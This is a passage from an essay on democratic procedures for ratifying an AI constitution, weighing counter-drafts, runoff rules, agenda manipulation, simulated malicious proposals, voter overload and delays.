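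The runoff's treatment of rejection also helps D. Suppose, as in the earlier counter-draft example, that 86 voters prefer D to the fallback. Under Bern's rules, A's 36 supporters could block D by voting no and get A instead. Under the combined sequence, blocking D would reject the whole menu and leave the fallback in place, because the runoff's loser never replaces the winner. A's supporters would have a reason to block D only if they preferred the fallback. They might well prefer it if they expected the developer to build something like A on its own initiative, which is another reason to fix the fallback in advance.

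### Where a drafter could still interfere

D survives this process, but a determined drafter could still bias the vote in other ways. Whoever appoints the panel could choose experts who share one view of what is feasible, and an appeal court would probably have to consult much the same experts. Whoever writes the poll could describe D as "doing nothing". The assembly could write a worse summary for a counter-draft than for its own draft. Beltoft and colleagues would have the same body draft both the majority and minority texts so that their quality doesn't differ. That makes sense if the body is fair-minded, but a minority is probably safer if it can write its own text and summary, as the signature right allows.

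The interval between the two rounds also leaves time for bargaining. Delemazure and colleagues note that in ordinary elections, losing candidates often negotiate over whom to support, and the finalists adjust their platforms. The sponsors of a procedure might similarly promise C's supporters that a vague clause will be read in their favour. Freezing the texts would not prevent such promises, but publishing them all might discourage them.

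None of these protections would stop someone from changing what people want. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, warns that people could manipulate society's values to bias an AI that learns from them. Unlike agenda-setting, this manipulation changes preferences, and it could continue after the vote. If C won, a company that had lost the argument over the menu could run a long advertising campaign to change the values the AI learns. A and B would give the company similar opportunities, unless better information and more reflection removed the campaign's effects.

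Someone first has to write the law that fixes the fallback and the thresholds, and on the sample ballot those choices alone can produce different winners. Beltoft and colleagues cite the political theorist Jon Elster for the general problem that a founding process cannot already have the authority it is meant to create. A national vote could reasonably start with an existing legislature, but nobody has an equivalent claim to start a worldwide one.

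### Dangerous or incoherent procedures

A critic could accept all this and still think that opening the menu is reckless. Baum cites the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned carefully and concluded that people should not have children, so that humanity would die out. If reflection can lead a person to that conclusion, a badly designed procedure might lead an AI to a similar one. Some sponsors might also intend harm.

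The best reply is that a dangerous text would be adopted only if it passed the panel, reached the runoff, beat its rival and persuaded a majority that it was better than the fallback. A closed menu would not guarantee safety either, because an official drafter could make a disastrous mistake and nobody else could offer an alternative.

Beltoft and colleagues tested open proposals in a simulation with 1,000 citizens and a committee of 50, half of them developers assumed to be honest. Malicious citizens kept proposing harmful provisions. The final document was at least 90% free of harmful provisions in 95% or more of the runs, as long as malicious citizens made up no more than 55% of the population.

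That result depends heavily on the developers. When at least three-quarters of the citizens were malicious, the typical document contained almost nothing harmful if developers had 75% of the seats, but was almost entirely harmful if they had only 25%. These runs also included citizens who disrupted the committee with false claims of disagreement. In a ratification vote, the developer is one of the parties most likely to steer the result, so reserving seats for it could bring back the problem that open nomination was meant to solve. The simulation also assumes that honest members recognize harm 85% of the time, which seems optimistic for a procedure whose effects nobody has seen.

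Another response is to build certain limits into every option. *Position* proposes a floor of accuracy, honesty, competence and predictable rules, on the grounds that almost any set of goals needs them. An AI could then not tell kindly meant lies, even if it concluded that idealized people would approve of them. Most voters would probably welcome such a floor, but whoever wrote it would be deciding those questions in place of the voters.

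### Too many texts for voters

The 5% threshold in the poll would allow up to 20 counter-drafts, and few people would read 20 technical texts. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* warns that AI will make citizens' initiatives cheaper and more frequent while weakening the deliberation that makes them legitimate.

Voters don't have to master every text, though. On an approval ballot they can mark the options they understand and ignore the rest, and they can take advice from groups they trust. Californians picked one insurance initiative out of five despite a very expensive campaign. The assembly could also publish a short comparison, along with its members' votes for each option.

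But insurance rates are familiar, and a driver who chose badly would find out from the next bill, while a voter choosing between A and B would get no such feedback. Voters who ignore unfamiliar texts would also favour whichever procedure was already well known, which is probably something like A.

A cap on the number of options would help. If the places went to the options with the most first choices, a cap of three would leave A, B and D on the sample ballot, and a cap of two would leave only A and B. The organizer should therefore set a generous cap, and do so before anyone writes a draft.

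### Developers who act first

The objection about time is the hardest to answer. If the sequence took as long to set up as British Columbia's assembly and the members met for 18 weekends, the first menu would take about two years. Counter-drafts, appeals and two rounds of voting would add about another year. The total of about three years is longer than Frazier would leave a constitution in place before a new council could replace it.

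Opening the process could add delays. In the simulation by Beltoft and colleagues, the committee could handle 20 items a round, but citizens sent it 20 proposals a round plus claims that existing provisions were contested. Even with no malicious citizens, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end. More reviewers would shorten the queue, but an organizer would have to budget for them.

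Landemore, in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, has the best reply. She would start with a consultation run through the AI companies' own chatbots, which could produce a draft constitution within months. People would then discuss and correct the draft online, and local assemblies and referendums would feed into a global assembly that could ratify, amend or replace it. If time ran out, the public would at least have the first draft. The consultation could plausibly move that fast, since Anthropic used an AI interviewer to question nearly 81,000 Claude users in one week.

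Landemore concedes that the first draft would have limited legitimacy. She cites an investigation by *The Economist* which found that the values of AI models are often more extreme than those of the average person in the 88 countries surveyed. A draft from those models would become the new fallback and the text everyone else had to amend, so the companies behind them would set the agenda for the slower stages. The draft would not bind those companies either. She expects a finished constitution to work more like the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which no court enforces but which governments face consequences for ignoring.

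An organizer could give the quick draft an expiry date so that it doesn't become permanent through neglect. The rule that applies after expiry would matter, because if the developers could then do as they liked, the author of the next menu could threaten voters with a very bad fallback.
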